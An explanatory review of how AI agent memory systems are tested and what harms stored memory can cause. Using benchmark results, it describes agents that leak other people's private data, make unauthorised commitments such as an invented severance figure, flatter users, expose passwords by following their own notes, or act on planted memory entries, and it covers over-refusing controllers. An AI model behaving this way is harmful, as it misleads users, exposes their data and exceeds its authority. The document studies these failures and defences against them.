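Liu and colleagues built BRIDGE to see how much of the complexity in agent memory improves results. BRIDGE has no graph, no reflection and no step for replacing old facts.

BRIDGE divides the history into blocks of up to about 2,000 tokens, usually one per session. For each block, a language model writes a note about the user's preferences, changes of circumstances and exact wording. The model also receives the ten previous notes, so it can recognise a continuing story. BRIDGE stores both the note and the original text.

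BRIDGE finds blocks with hybrid retrieval, which combines a search by meaning with a search by words. The search by meaning ranks the notes by cosine similarity, and the search by words uses BM25 on the notes and the original text together. Their scores have different scales, so BRIDGE keeps only the ranks. Like AgentIR, it combines them by reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each block across the two searches.

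Suppose Maya asks when the Olive Tree closes. One block ranks first in the search by meaning and tenth in the search by words, and another ranks third in both.

| Block | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 | 0.0307 |
| Ranks 3 and 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 | 0.0317 |

The second block wins because both searches rank it fairly high and the constant 60 shrinks the advantage of first place. Without the constant, the scores would be 1.10 and 0.67, and the first block would win.

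Rewarding agreement between the two searches could rank a block that is only vaguely related above an exact match for an unusual name. BRIDGE keeps the top 60 blocks from each search. If a block scores nothing for a list it is missing from, a block that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A block that comes last in both scores 2/120, or 0.0167, and ranks above it.

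BRIDGE selects the ten blocks with the highest combined scores. It shows the three closest in meaning as original text and the others as notes. It then sorts all ten by date, so the reader can see that Maya lived in Leeds before she moved to York. Without this sorting, accuracy on LongMemEval-S's questions about changed facts fell by 7.7 points. Removing the original text lowered accuracy on questions about the assistant's own statements from 98.2% to 67.9%.

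Hybrid retrieval, which combines BM25 word matching with embedding search, protects against choosing the wrong search more than it improves every result. On EverMemBench's questions about updated rules, BRIDGE scored 52.2% with both searches, 73.9% with BM25 alone and 36.1% with embeddings alone. On BEAM's questions about following preferences, removing the embedding search lowered the score by 13.5 points. The value of BM25 also depends on the material. On 98 questions about papers full of distinctive model names, *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* found that adding BM25 raised Simple RAG's score by 0.50 points out of 10 and Mem0's by 0.29. Adding BM25 helped much less consistently on the papers about agent memory.

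### BRIDGE on the standard benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE with published results that used the same reader models.

| Benchmark | Reader | BRIDGE | Published system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4o | 84.6% | EmergenceMem, 86.0% |
| BEAM (100,000 tokens) | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.370 | LIGHT, 0.345 |
| EverMemBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.4% | MemOS, 42.6% |
| EverMemBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | MemOS, 59.3% |

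The differences on LongMemEval-S and BEAM are too small to show which system is better. BRIDGE leads on BEAM only with the faulty measure for ordering events included. Without it, BRIDGE scores 0.360 and LIGHT scores 0.375. BRIDGE's lead of about 6 points on EverMemBench is clearer, although Gemini 3 Flash scored another 7 points higher when it read the full history.

These comparisons use the same reader but don't control for the prompts or the amount of retrieved text. The researchers describe EmergenceMem as the best earlier system on LongMemEval-S, but their bibliography lists a Mastra AI post with a claimed score of about 95% in its title. The results therefore show that a simple design can match several prominent complex memories on tests of recall, but not that BRIDGE equals all of them. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a graph or a reflection step is worth adding.

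With the same stored notes, changing the reader model from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Flash raised BRIDGE's score on LongMemEval-S from 84.8% to 88.0%. This change made more difference than the choice between BRIDGE and EmergenceMem.

### Requests that never mention the memory

Liu and colleagues then wrote five tests, which they call probes, to see whether a memory affects an agent's work. Each probe has 20 invented scenarios about software. In each scenario, the history contains a rule or a pattern, and the final request is an ordinary task with no mention of it.

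In one scenario, the history has ten sessions, and only one includes a discussion of an outage. In that discussion, the user remarks that every public endpoint (an address where a web service accepts requests) must have rate limiting, which caps how often anyone can use it. The other sessions are about other subjects. Later, the user asks for a new endpoint for resetting forgotten passwords. The answer passes only if it includes rate limiting.

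A second probe uses bans, such as a rule against a programming command that once let an attacker into the system. In two more probes, the history never states the memory. One history contains six pieces of code that share the same conventions, and the other shows someone handling four incidents with the same steps. The last probe reuses the stated rules in a five-turn conversation, with a language model playing the user.

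GPT-4.1-mini generated the answers for each memory system, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether they followed the rule or pattern. The last column shows results for GPT-5, a stronger model, given the full history and instructions to look for relevant rules.

| What the history contains | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | GPT-5 with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated rule | 40% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
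| A stated ban | 75% | 90% | 65% | 55% | 95% |
| A coding style shown by example | 46% | 47% | 76% | 81% | 95% |
| A procedure shown by example | 50% | 55% | 49% | 88% | 84% |
| A stated rule, over five turns | 55% | 75% | 70% | 40% | 95% |

LangMem, which stores atomic facts, did best on stated rules. It saved the rule about rate limiting as a separate entry labelled as a project constraint, which made it hard for the reader to miss. BRIDGE did best on patterns because its notes describe a whole session and keep the steps in order. An extractor designed to save separate facts may save nothing when nobody states the pattern. Instructing LangMem to look for patterns raised its score on procedures from 53.5% to 67.4% in a separate run, still well below BRIDGE's.

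The amount of text may also have affected the results, since the probes didn't fix how much each system supplied. BRIDGE gave the reader about 15,200 characters, Graphiti 12,900, LangMem 5,700 and Mem0 2,300. But the amount of text alone can't explain the results, because LangMem did better than BRIDGE on rules while supplying much less text, and Graphiti did far worse than BRIDGE on procedures while supplying nearly as much.

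LangMem's advantage also depended on the rule standing out. When the researchers lengthened the histories with sessions on closely related topics, its score on stated rules fell from 83.3% to 42.9%, about the same as BRIDGE's 43.8%. BRIDGE kept its lead on procedures when the history included a competing procedure.

### Rules that the reader saw but didn't apply

BRIDGE scored 35% even though it retrieved the block containing the rule in all 20 scenarios. In 12 of the 13 failures, the reader had the block's original text. In the password scenario, BRIDGE's answer left out rate limiting, except to suggest it at the end as something to consider.

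Liu and colleagues changed only how they presented the retrieved material to the reader. An extra model call read the notes, picked out up to six standing instructions and put them at the top of the prompt. As a control, the extra call wrote a general summary instead. The hardest version in the table has the longer histories with related topics.

| What the reader saw | Original scenarios | Hardest version |
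|---|---|---|
| The usual prompt | 10 of 19 (52.6%) | 8 of 19 (42.1%) |
| General summary first | 8 of 20 (40.0%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Standing rules first | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |

Putting the rules first nearly eliminated the failures in the original scenarios and didn't harm BRIDGE's results on patterns. A higher importance score for retrieval would have made little difference, because the rule was already in the prompt.

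The control is imperfect because the heading above the standing rules included an instruction to apply them, and the heading above the summary didn't. Some of the gain may come from that reminder rather than the list itself, although the reader already had a general instruction to apply remembered rules. Either explanation supports the earlier advice to put a user's standing instructions in a short profile that appears in every prompt. A profile would also have worked in the 3 of the hardest version's 20 scenarios where BRIDGE didn't retrieve the rule.

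### How reliable the probe results are

Results vary between runs: the same BRIDGE system scored 35% on stated rules in the first table and 52.6% in the second. With 20 scenarios, one different outcome changes the score by 5 points. The researchers repeated four of the probes three or four times and don't interpret differences smaller than about 15 points.

| Average over four runs | BRIDGE | LangMem |
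|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | 42.7% | 78.9% |
| Procedures | 88.9% | 57.8% |

Both gaps are still much larger than the variation between runs. Their direction also stayed the same with two other reader models and in 87 new scenarios about hospitals, legal work and finance, although each combination of probe and field had only four to eight scenarios.

The size of BRIDGE's lead on procedures is much less certain. It was 33 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, 16 with GPT-5 and only 4 with GPT-4.1-mini, which accepted nearly every system's answers. LangMem's lead on stated rules was steadier, at 45, 40 and 35 points.

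Language models wrote all the scenarios. The judge checked only whether an answer followed the rule, not whether the code worked. The main reader, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025, and a newer model might notice more of the rules it reads. The probes also contain no requests where applying a remembered rule would be wrong, so a system that applied every rule to every request would pass.

### A test procedure for builders

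A builder can adapt this approach to a particular agent. To test Maya's assistant, the builder would give it a history in which she mentions in passing her rule about deposits, then ask it to book a restaurant that requires a deposit. The assistant passes if it asks before paying.

The builder should run the same requests with no memory, with a simple hybrid search like BRIDGE's, and with the proposed system. If the history fits in the context window, a run with the full history is also useful. All runs need the same reader model and the same judge, and those that retrieve text should retrieve about the same amount. Some models would ask about a deposit even without memory, and the run with no memory shows when that happens, so that the builder doesn't count it as a benefit of the memory.

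Each result then needs two marks, one for whether the system retrieved the rule and one for whether the assistant followed it. The overall pass rate combines them:

P(pass) = P(found) × P(followed | found) + P(missed) × P(followed | missed)

BRIDGE found every rule and followed 35% of them, so its pass rate was 1.00 × 0.35 = 0.35. A hypothetical system that found 40% of the rules, followed 80% of those, and happened to comply in 5% of the other cases would have the same pass rate: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.35. The pass rate alone doesn't show that BRIDGE needs a clearer prompt while the hypothetical system needs better storage or search.

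Some requests should also test whether the assistant avoids interrupting the user unnecessarily. If Maya has since told it that deposits under £20 are fine, it should pay a £10 deposit without checking with her first.

Twenty scenarios are enough to reveal a large failure but not to choose between similar systems. If the true pass rate is 50%, one run of 20 independent scenarios will usually score within about 22 percentage points of it. With 100 scenarios, the margin is about 10 points. Repeating the same 20 scenarios measures how consistently the agent behaves in them, but not how it handles other situations.

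Before running any of these tests, the builder should check that the memory works. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that a missing software package turned off word search for an entire phase of its tests, and the only sign was a warning when the data was loaded. In another case, a link to an empty folder made most searches return nothing, without an error message. The paper recommends starting with a question whose answer is known to be in the store, and checking that both kinds of search are on and that the amount of returned text matches the budget.

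## Checking how memory changes an agent's conduct

An agent can recall everything correctly and still behave worse than it would with no memory. The table gives four ways this could happen to Maya's assistant, and only the last requires a false entry.

| Change in conduct | Entry in the store | What the assistant does later |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees too readily | Maya believes that detox tea prevents migraines | Recommends the tea when she asks what prevents migraines |
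| It carries a fact into the wrong setting | Maya sees a doctor about migraines | Mentions the migraines in an email to her landlord |
| It repeats its own mistake | The assistant's note on booking a hotel, a task in which it emailed her passport number | Follows the note and emails the number again |
| It acts on a planted entry | "Maya has approved all deposits", which she never said | Pays a deposit without asking |

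A test of recall would count all four as successes.

### Conduct as the memory grows

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied agents whose memories filled up with ordinary work, without any attacker. The agents worked as office assistants, handling emails, memos and scheduling in three settings. Two were invented, a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient histories and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 messages. The third used real mailboxes from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

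Enron's emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so even an agent without memory committed more violations over time. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers gave the agent the same 40 requests after every 200 messages. Before each test, they reset the agent and replayed the messages up to that point to rebuild its memory. The agent couldn't save anything from the requests, so one test couldn't affect the next.

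For each request, the same model also wrote an answer without memory. The researchers attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Violations included leaking private details, making unauthorised commitments and contradicting established facts.

They compared eight memory designs: a full log, a short-term store of recent messages, a long-term store searched by meaning, the generative agents' memory stream, MemoryBank, MemGPT, Self-Controlled Memory (which often retrieves summaries) and MemTree (which arranges entries in a tree). In the two invented settings, as the history grew, the violation rate climbed to between 30% and 50% for the designs that searched widely and kept entries longest, including the long-term store, generative agents, Self-Controlled Memory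 and MemTree. The short-term store's rate stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. On Enron, the rates were lower but rose in the same way.

The researchers also shuffled the messages before building the memory. Several designs still got worse as their stores grew, which suggests the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. MemTree was an exception, as its rate dropped substantially when the researchers shuffled individual messages.

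### Design features that went with the rise

Designs that searched the whole history by meaning, with little preference for recent entries, tended to get worse fastest. A wide search is more likely to bring back an entry about a different patient with the same illness. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant answers a diabetic patient's question about medication using another diabetic patient's records.

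Designs that often retrieved summaries had higher violation rates than those that retrieved the original text. In another example, one email offered an employee £15,000 in severance pay and a second offered another employee £25,000. A summary of these emails gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

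Generative agents combine wide search with summaries, and their rate rose fastest in the medical practice, where many patients had similar histories. But the eight designs differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much either feature contributed. The short-term store is safer, but an assistant that searches only recent messages would lose Maya's rule about deposits.

### How far to trust the rates

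The researchers built the 40-request stress test from requests that had caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot run, so the rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. Randomly chosen requests produced the same upward trend at lower rates.

The language model that judged the answers also reported too many violations. It attributed 161 violations to memory in 855 pairs of answers, but a person who checked those pairs agreed with only 81 of them. The judge was right about 62% of these violations in the medical practice and 29% in the registrar's office. If those figures held throughout, a measured rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 25% in the medical practice and 12% in the registrar's office.

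The judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe answers written with memory but only 5% of those written without it, so its mistakes may also become more common as the store fills. This weakens Al-Tawaha and colleagues' argument that the judge's mistakes don't depend on the amount of memory and so can't explain the rise. The Enron results are better evidence, because there the judge agreed with the person on 98.9% of the answers written with memory.

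### Agents that follow their own bad notes

A second experiment, which needed no judge, used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that can read a user's files and run commands. Both keep memory in plain text files. In a typical task, a developer asks the agent to write a script that checks whether a service is working, and the agent saves a note on the procedure. In a later session, the developer asks it to run the check. The agent follows its note and exposes passwords in the process.

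The researchers replaced the real passwords with unique strings and searched the agent's answers, files and tool log for them. Before each of 20 tasks, they added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless conversations about software to the agent's memory. The share of tasks in which the agent exposed a string rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. For GPT-5.4, it levelled off at 10% (2 of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (6 of 20) on SecLaw. The share rose fastest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and slowest for Claude Opus 4.6. No agent pointed out that the procedure was unsafe.

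Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two causes. A longer memory may weaken the effect of safety instructions, and frequent routine talk about services and settings may make the agent less cautious with passwords. The experiment can't separate these, because all the added text was about software. Adding the same amount of text about cooking would show whether length alone has an effect.

### Agreeing with a familiar user

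Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Agreement is often correct, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should correct, qualify or resist. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite such agreement, each for a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models, varying the material placed before each message.

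| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's conversations | +3.53 points |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions | +2.42 points |
| Conversations with an invented user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Science and coding questions only | −1.45 points |

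A profile matching the user raised agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference, and neither did length by itself, so personal content seems to be the cause, although another person's conversations also raised agreement slightly. A profile had the strongest effect when it came directly before the question, which is a problem for the earlier advice to put a short profile in every prompt. One answer is to limit the profile to instructions and restrictions, and leave out the user's opinions and self-descriptions.

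The wording of the message mattered more than the profile. Without any memory, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Training may contribute too. In three datasets of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't teach flattery as broadly as many people assume, though they didn't test this by training a model on the datasets.

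The kind of memory also affects an agent's conduct. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that real conversations with a user were associated with a 25% increase in agreement for Llama 4 Scout, while a memory profile made no statistically significant difference. Personal context increased agreement in every model tested except GPT 5.1. For some models, invented conversations had about as much effect as the user's own.

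### Leakage between topics

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for sycophancy and leakage between topics. In each case, the model received 4 to 16 memories about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the memories were about one part of the user's life and were irrelevant to the question, which was about another. In 200 more, the memories contained the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question called for an objective answer. Another 100 cases required the model to use a memory, so a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring them all. The table gives failure rates.

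| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Not using a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are far higher than a typical user would see. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also asked each leakage and sycophancy question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. If a model gave a bad answer 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, this rule would produce a failure rate of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

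When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate. Turning memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially. The failures therefore depended largely on which memories the model received. Leakage was worst when the model had memories about education and was asked about health.

### Whether an entry is admissible

A program can check each entry after retrieval and before the model reads it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, separate an entry's relevance from its admissibility, meaning whether the agent may use it for this request. Admissibility depends on three things:

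- **Scope:** whether the entry belongs to the person or project that the request concerns.
- **Policy:** whether the rules allow its use for this purpose.
- **Lifecycle:** whether the entry's state, such as current or superseded, suits the question.

Each of the three is marked "yes", "no" or "unresolved". Any "no" makes the entry inadmissible, and three "yes" marks make it admissible. Any other combination leaves the entry unresolved.

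The table applies the rule to the earlier example of "Maya lives in Leeds" after her move to York.

| Request | Scope | Policy | Lifecycle | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya asks where to send a parcel | Yes | Yes | No | Exclude |
| Maya asks where she lived in April | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use |
| Maya asks for her old address, but the entry's owner is unrecorded | Unresolved | Yes | Yes | Unresolved |

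One of the paper's cases resembles the second row. A patient asked how the timing of their diabetes medicine had changed, and answering required all the schedules that had since been replaced.

Scope is the easiest part to enforce if every entry has a reliable owner label. Across 3,767 queries, restricting the search to the right person's records raised the share of required entries in the top 20 results from 43.2% to 53.3%, because other people's entries no longer took up places. Whoever governs a shared memory has to decide who may set these labels.

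Judging admissibility from the text alone works much less well. In 72 test cases, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rejected 5.9% of the entries that an answer required, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 2.0%. In a separate set of constructed scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rejected 27% of admissible entries, Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 53%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 59%. When the researchers allowed at most 1% of required entries to be lost, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations, and no setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash met the limit.

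People also find part of this judgement hard. Two annotators almost always agreed on whose entry it was, but they agreed barely more often than chance on whether a rule prohibited its use. Prohibited entries were rare in the sample, so the second result is uncertain. Still, a builder who wants a program to apply a policy should record the permission when the agent writes the entry.

### Whether confidence and consistency support it

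An admissible entry can still be wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, describe a program that decides whether to trust the retrieved entries as a group. It calculates three signals:

- **Relevance** is the highest cosine similarity between the query and any entry.
- **Reliability** is *s̄*(1 − φ)², where *s̄* is the average similarity among the relevant entries and φ is the share of pairs that contradict each other.
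- **Risk** is a number for how serious a mistake would be, based on the topic. Health, law and finance score high.

The controller turns each signal into a list of 16 numbers and combines the lists into one. The length of the combined list, rescaled to between 0 and 1, gives the confidence *C*. Consistency, α, is the cosine similarity between the combined list and the list for relevance. The final score is

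*C*_final = *C* × (0.3 + 0.7α)

The controller uses thresholds of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to decide whether to use the memories fully, use them as a supplement, leave them out, or decline to answer.

Suppose Maya asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The assistant retrieves one entry in which her doctor approves it, one in which her doctor advises against it, and one listing her other tablets. Their average similarity is 0.8, and one of the three pairs conflicts, so reliability is 0.8 × (2/3)² = 0.36. Without the conflict it would be 0.8. Health questions have a risk of 0.85. If these signals produce a confidence of 0.18 and a consistency of 0.95, the final score is 0.18 × 0.965 = 0.17, and the assistant declines to answer. (The last two inputs are invented, because they depend on how the developer calibrates the controller.)

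Consistency hardly affects the decision. Its average was 0.950 when the controller decided correctly and 0.946 when it didn't, a difference that changes the final score by about 0.3%. The name is also misleading, because contradictions between entries affect reliability directly but affect consistency only through the combined list.

The researchers tested the controller with memories that contained both the correct answer and common misconceptions. The table gives the share of false answers.

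| Model | No memory | All memories in the prompt | With the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23.0% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The controller undid the harm that conflicting memories caused Gemma, but Gemma still did no better than it did with no memory. DeepSeek handled the conflicts well without the controller. On high-risk questions, the controller reduced false answers to zero for both models, partly because the researchers counted refusals to answer as safe. In one comparison, DeepSeek with the controller refused 87.7% of all questions, although the correct answer was always among the memories. It refused just as often when given all the memories without the controller, so the controller wasn't the main cause.

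The controller chose correctly between using and rejecting the memories 61.2% of the time, while always making the more common choice would have been right 58.1% of the time. This is a small gain for a mechanism with so many parts, although the controller is fast, at about 0.14 milliseconds per decision.

### What stricter checks cost

Pulipaka and colleagues tested filtering memories by similarity. Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 cut leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to use a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%, because the filter had removed nearly everything. Having another language model choose the memories had smaller effects. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, since a user's belief about migraines is relevant to a question about migraines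 and so passes a filter for relevance.

Instructions about how to use memories gave a better balance. The most successful prompt told the model to distinguish relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved entries and predicts, before the agent answers, whether there will be a violation. It caught 97.0% of the violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. Judging by the published scores, only about 54% and 40% of its warnings were right, respectively, and its training labels contained many false alarms. Deleting an entry after every warning would therefore remove a lot of good information. The agent could instead respond to a warning by answering without the entry or asking the user to confirm it.

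### Corrupted memory and its repair

A planted entry stays in the store between sessions. The agent may act on it, record the action as a success, and later retrieve that record too. Removing the planted entry then leaves the agent's own records in place.

In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a repair method called DREAM on agents with deliberately corrupted memories. DREAM gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the entry's similarity score by it. Repeated checks lower the weights of suspicious entries and restore those of stable, useful ones. If a planted entry has a similarity of 0.90 and its weight falls to 0.1, its adjusted score is 0.09. A genuine entry with a similarity of 0.50 and a weight of 0.95 would then rank above it, with an adjusted score of 0.48.

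The table shows results for an agent that answers questions about hospital records. A-MemGuard is an earlier defence that compares entries and stores suspicious ones separately.

| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy | Claude Haiku 4.5: attacks that succeeded | Claude Haiku 4.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 70.8% | 62.5% | 45.8% |
| Language model as auditor | 100.0% | 79.7% | 47.1% | 72.2% |
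| A-MemGuard | 65.2% | 73.9% | 11.8% | 71.1% |
| DREAM | 2.1% | 85.0% | 3.7% | 75.0% |

Accuracy here means accuracy on ordinary questions, so the repair didn't work by making the agent ignore its memory. The auditor did better than DREAM against another form of corruption, stopping all attacks on a question-answering agent, while DREAM let 12% through.

The method assumes that only a small part of the memory is corrupt and looks for entries that behave differently from the rest. It might also down-weight a legitimate entry that is unlike the others, such as a single note about an allergy. Down-weighting leaves the planted text in the store, so someone still has to delete it.

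### The same tasks with memory empty, filled and partly wrong

A builder can combine these methods in one test by running each task three times with the same model and instructions, once with an empty memory, once with accurate entries, and once with a copy of those entries in which some are wrong. The wrong entries should include an outdated fact, a fact about another person, a contradiction and a bad procedure in the agent's own words. The agent works from a read-only copy of the memory each time, as in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study, so that nothing it does in one task affects the next.

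The tasks should cover several kinds of conduct. Maya's assistant might have to correct a mistaken belief, write to her landlord without mentioning her health, and ask before paying a deposit. Some tasks should require a memory, since an agent that ignored its store would otherwise get a perfect score. The table shows invented results for 100 tasks.

| Memory | Tasks failed | Failed only with memory | Failed only without memory |
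|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8 | – | – |
| Accurate | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Partly wrong | 27 | 21 | 2 |

The last two columns are more informative than the totals. Accurate memory added nine failures and removed three. If memory made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the builder needs more tasks before concluding that accurate memory increases failures. With the partly wrong store, the split is 21 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

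If accurate memory causes failures, a fourth run can help explain them. This run uses a store of the same length filled with neutral text, like the science and coding questions in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. If the failures persist, the length of the memory is the more likely cause. If they disappear, the builder should look at the personal content.

The builder should repeat the test as the store grows and whenever the model changes. In the experiments with the three-signal controller, the same kind of conflicting memories more than doubled Gemma's false answers and cut DeepSeek's by almost three-quarters.

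## Measuring trust by what agents do

Counting an agent's mistakes doesn't measure how much the agent relies on others or how far others can rely on it. "Trust" can refer to three quantities that need separate measurements. Suppose Maya gives her assistant her card details and lets it make reservations with a restaurant's booking agent.

| Quantity | Who takes the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How much the agent trusts others | The agent, on its user's behalf | The assistant pays a deposit before the restaurant's agent confirms the table |
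| How far the agent repays trust | Whoever relies on the agent | The assistant spends only what Maya agreed to |
| How much people rely on the agent | The user | Maya lets the assistant book without checking its choices |

A high score on one measure is little evidence of a high score on the others. An assistant that pays strangers in advance is trusting, but that doesn't make it safe to trust with Maya's card. Maya may also rely heavily on an assistant that doesn't deserve her trust.

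### The trust game

Most researchers measure the first two quantities with the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Two strangers each start with $10. The first player, the trustor, decides how much to send. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to the second player, the trustee, who decides how much to return.

Suppose the trustor sends $5. The trustee receives $15 and returns $7.50, so the trustor ends with $12.50 and the trustee with $17.50. The trustor's trust is 5/10, or 0.5 of the endowment. The trustee's trustworthiness is 7.5/15, or 0.5 of the amount received.

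In general, a trustor who sends *s* dollars and gets back a share *r* of the tripled amount ends with

10 − *s* + 3*rs* = 10 + *s*(3*r* − 1)

Sending money therefore pays only if the trustee returns more than a third of what they receive. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and a trustor who expects this sends nothing. Each then keeps their $10, although together they could have had $40.

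Berg and colleagues kept the players anonymous and had each pair play only once, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment could explain the results. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary in an online handbook of experimental economics, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money. Of the 28 trustees whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned at most $1 and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent, a split that an average would hide.

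In a second version, 28 new pairs first read a report of what the earlier pairs had done.

| | No report | With a report |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average returned | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Trustor's average gain | −$0.50 | $1.10 |

(EconPort lists the first average return as $4.56, but its figure for the trustors' average loss implies $4.66.) The rise in the amount sent was not statistically significant, and the evidence for the rise in returns was weak.

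The amount sent also measures more than trust, because some trustors may simply be generous. Human trustors have lost money on average in many experiments, and Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. To separate trust from generosity, researchers use a dictator game, in which the second player can't return anything. The difference between the amounts sent in the two games is a better estimate of trust.

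### GPT-4 as a trustor

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play the trustor as 53 invented characters and compared the results with those of earlier experiments on people.

| Player | Trust game | Dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust behaviour was close to that of people. Both sent more when a return was possible. On these figures, though, the chance of a return accounts for 40% of what people sent and only 9% of what GPT-4 sent, so most of GPT-4's apparent trust looks like generosity.

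A second comparison supports their conclusion better. Players could keep a fixed sum or take a risk with a 46% chance of success. The outcome depended on either another person or a gamble. Among GPT-4's characters, 72% took the risk when it depended on a person and 21% when it depended on a gamble. Among humans, the figures were 54% and 29%.

Most of the models sent less when prompted not to trust the other player, but only a few sent more when prompted to trust. Most also sent more to women than to men, and more to humans than to other agents. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful for its method, which later researchers adapted.

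### Whether agents act on their stated beliefs

Asking an agent how it will behave would take much less effort than watching it. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether the answers are reliable. They asked three models how nine personal attributes, such as age, political views and openness, affect trust. Each model ranked the possible values of each attribute, for example from the most trusting age group to the least, and then played the trustor as each of 50 characters.

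The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the predicted order with the order of the average amounts sent. The table gives the median over the nine attributes.

| Question asked before the game | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in general, without the rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust in general, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

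Explaining the game beforehand did not improve the predictions overall. Asking for dollar amounts gave the most accurate rankings only for Gemma, although Mannekote and colleagues claim this more generally. For the smaller Llama, it gave the least accurate rankings. The dollar predictions also exaggerated the effects of some attributes. All three models predicted that openness would explain more than half of the variation in the amounts sent, overestimating its share by at least 54 percentage points.

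These correlations are rough. If an attribute has five values, an average of about ten characters share each value. An attribute with two values, such as citizenship, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

The researchers then put each model's own beliefs into the prompt before it played. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. When they supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, the characters' behaviour matched those beliefs poorly, with correlations of 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. BRIDGE's reader also often failed to follow rules in its prompt. Telling an agent in its prompt how to behave is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave.

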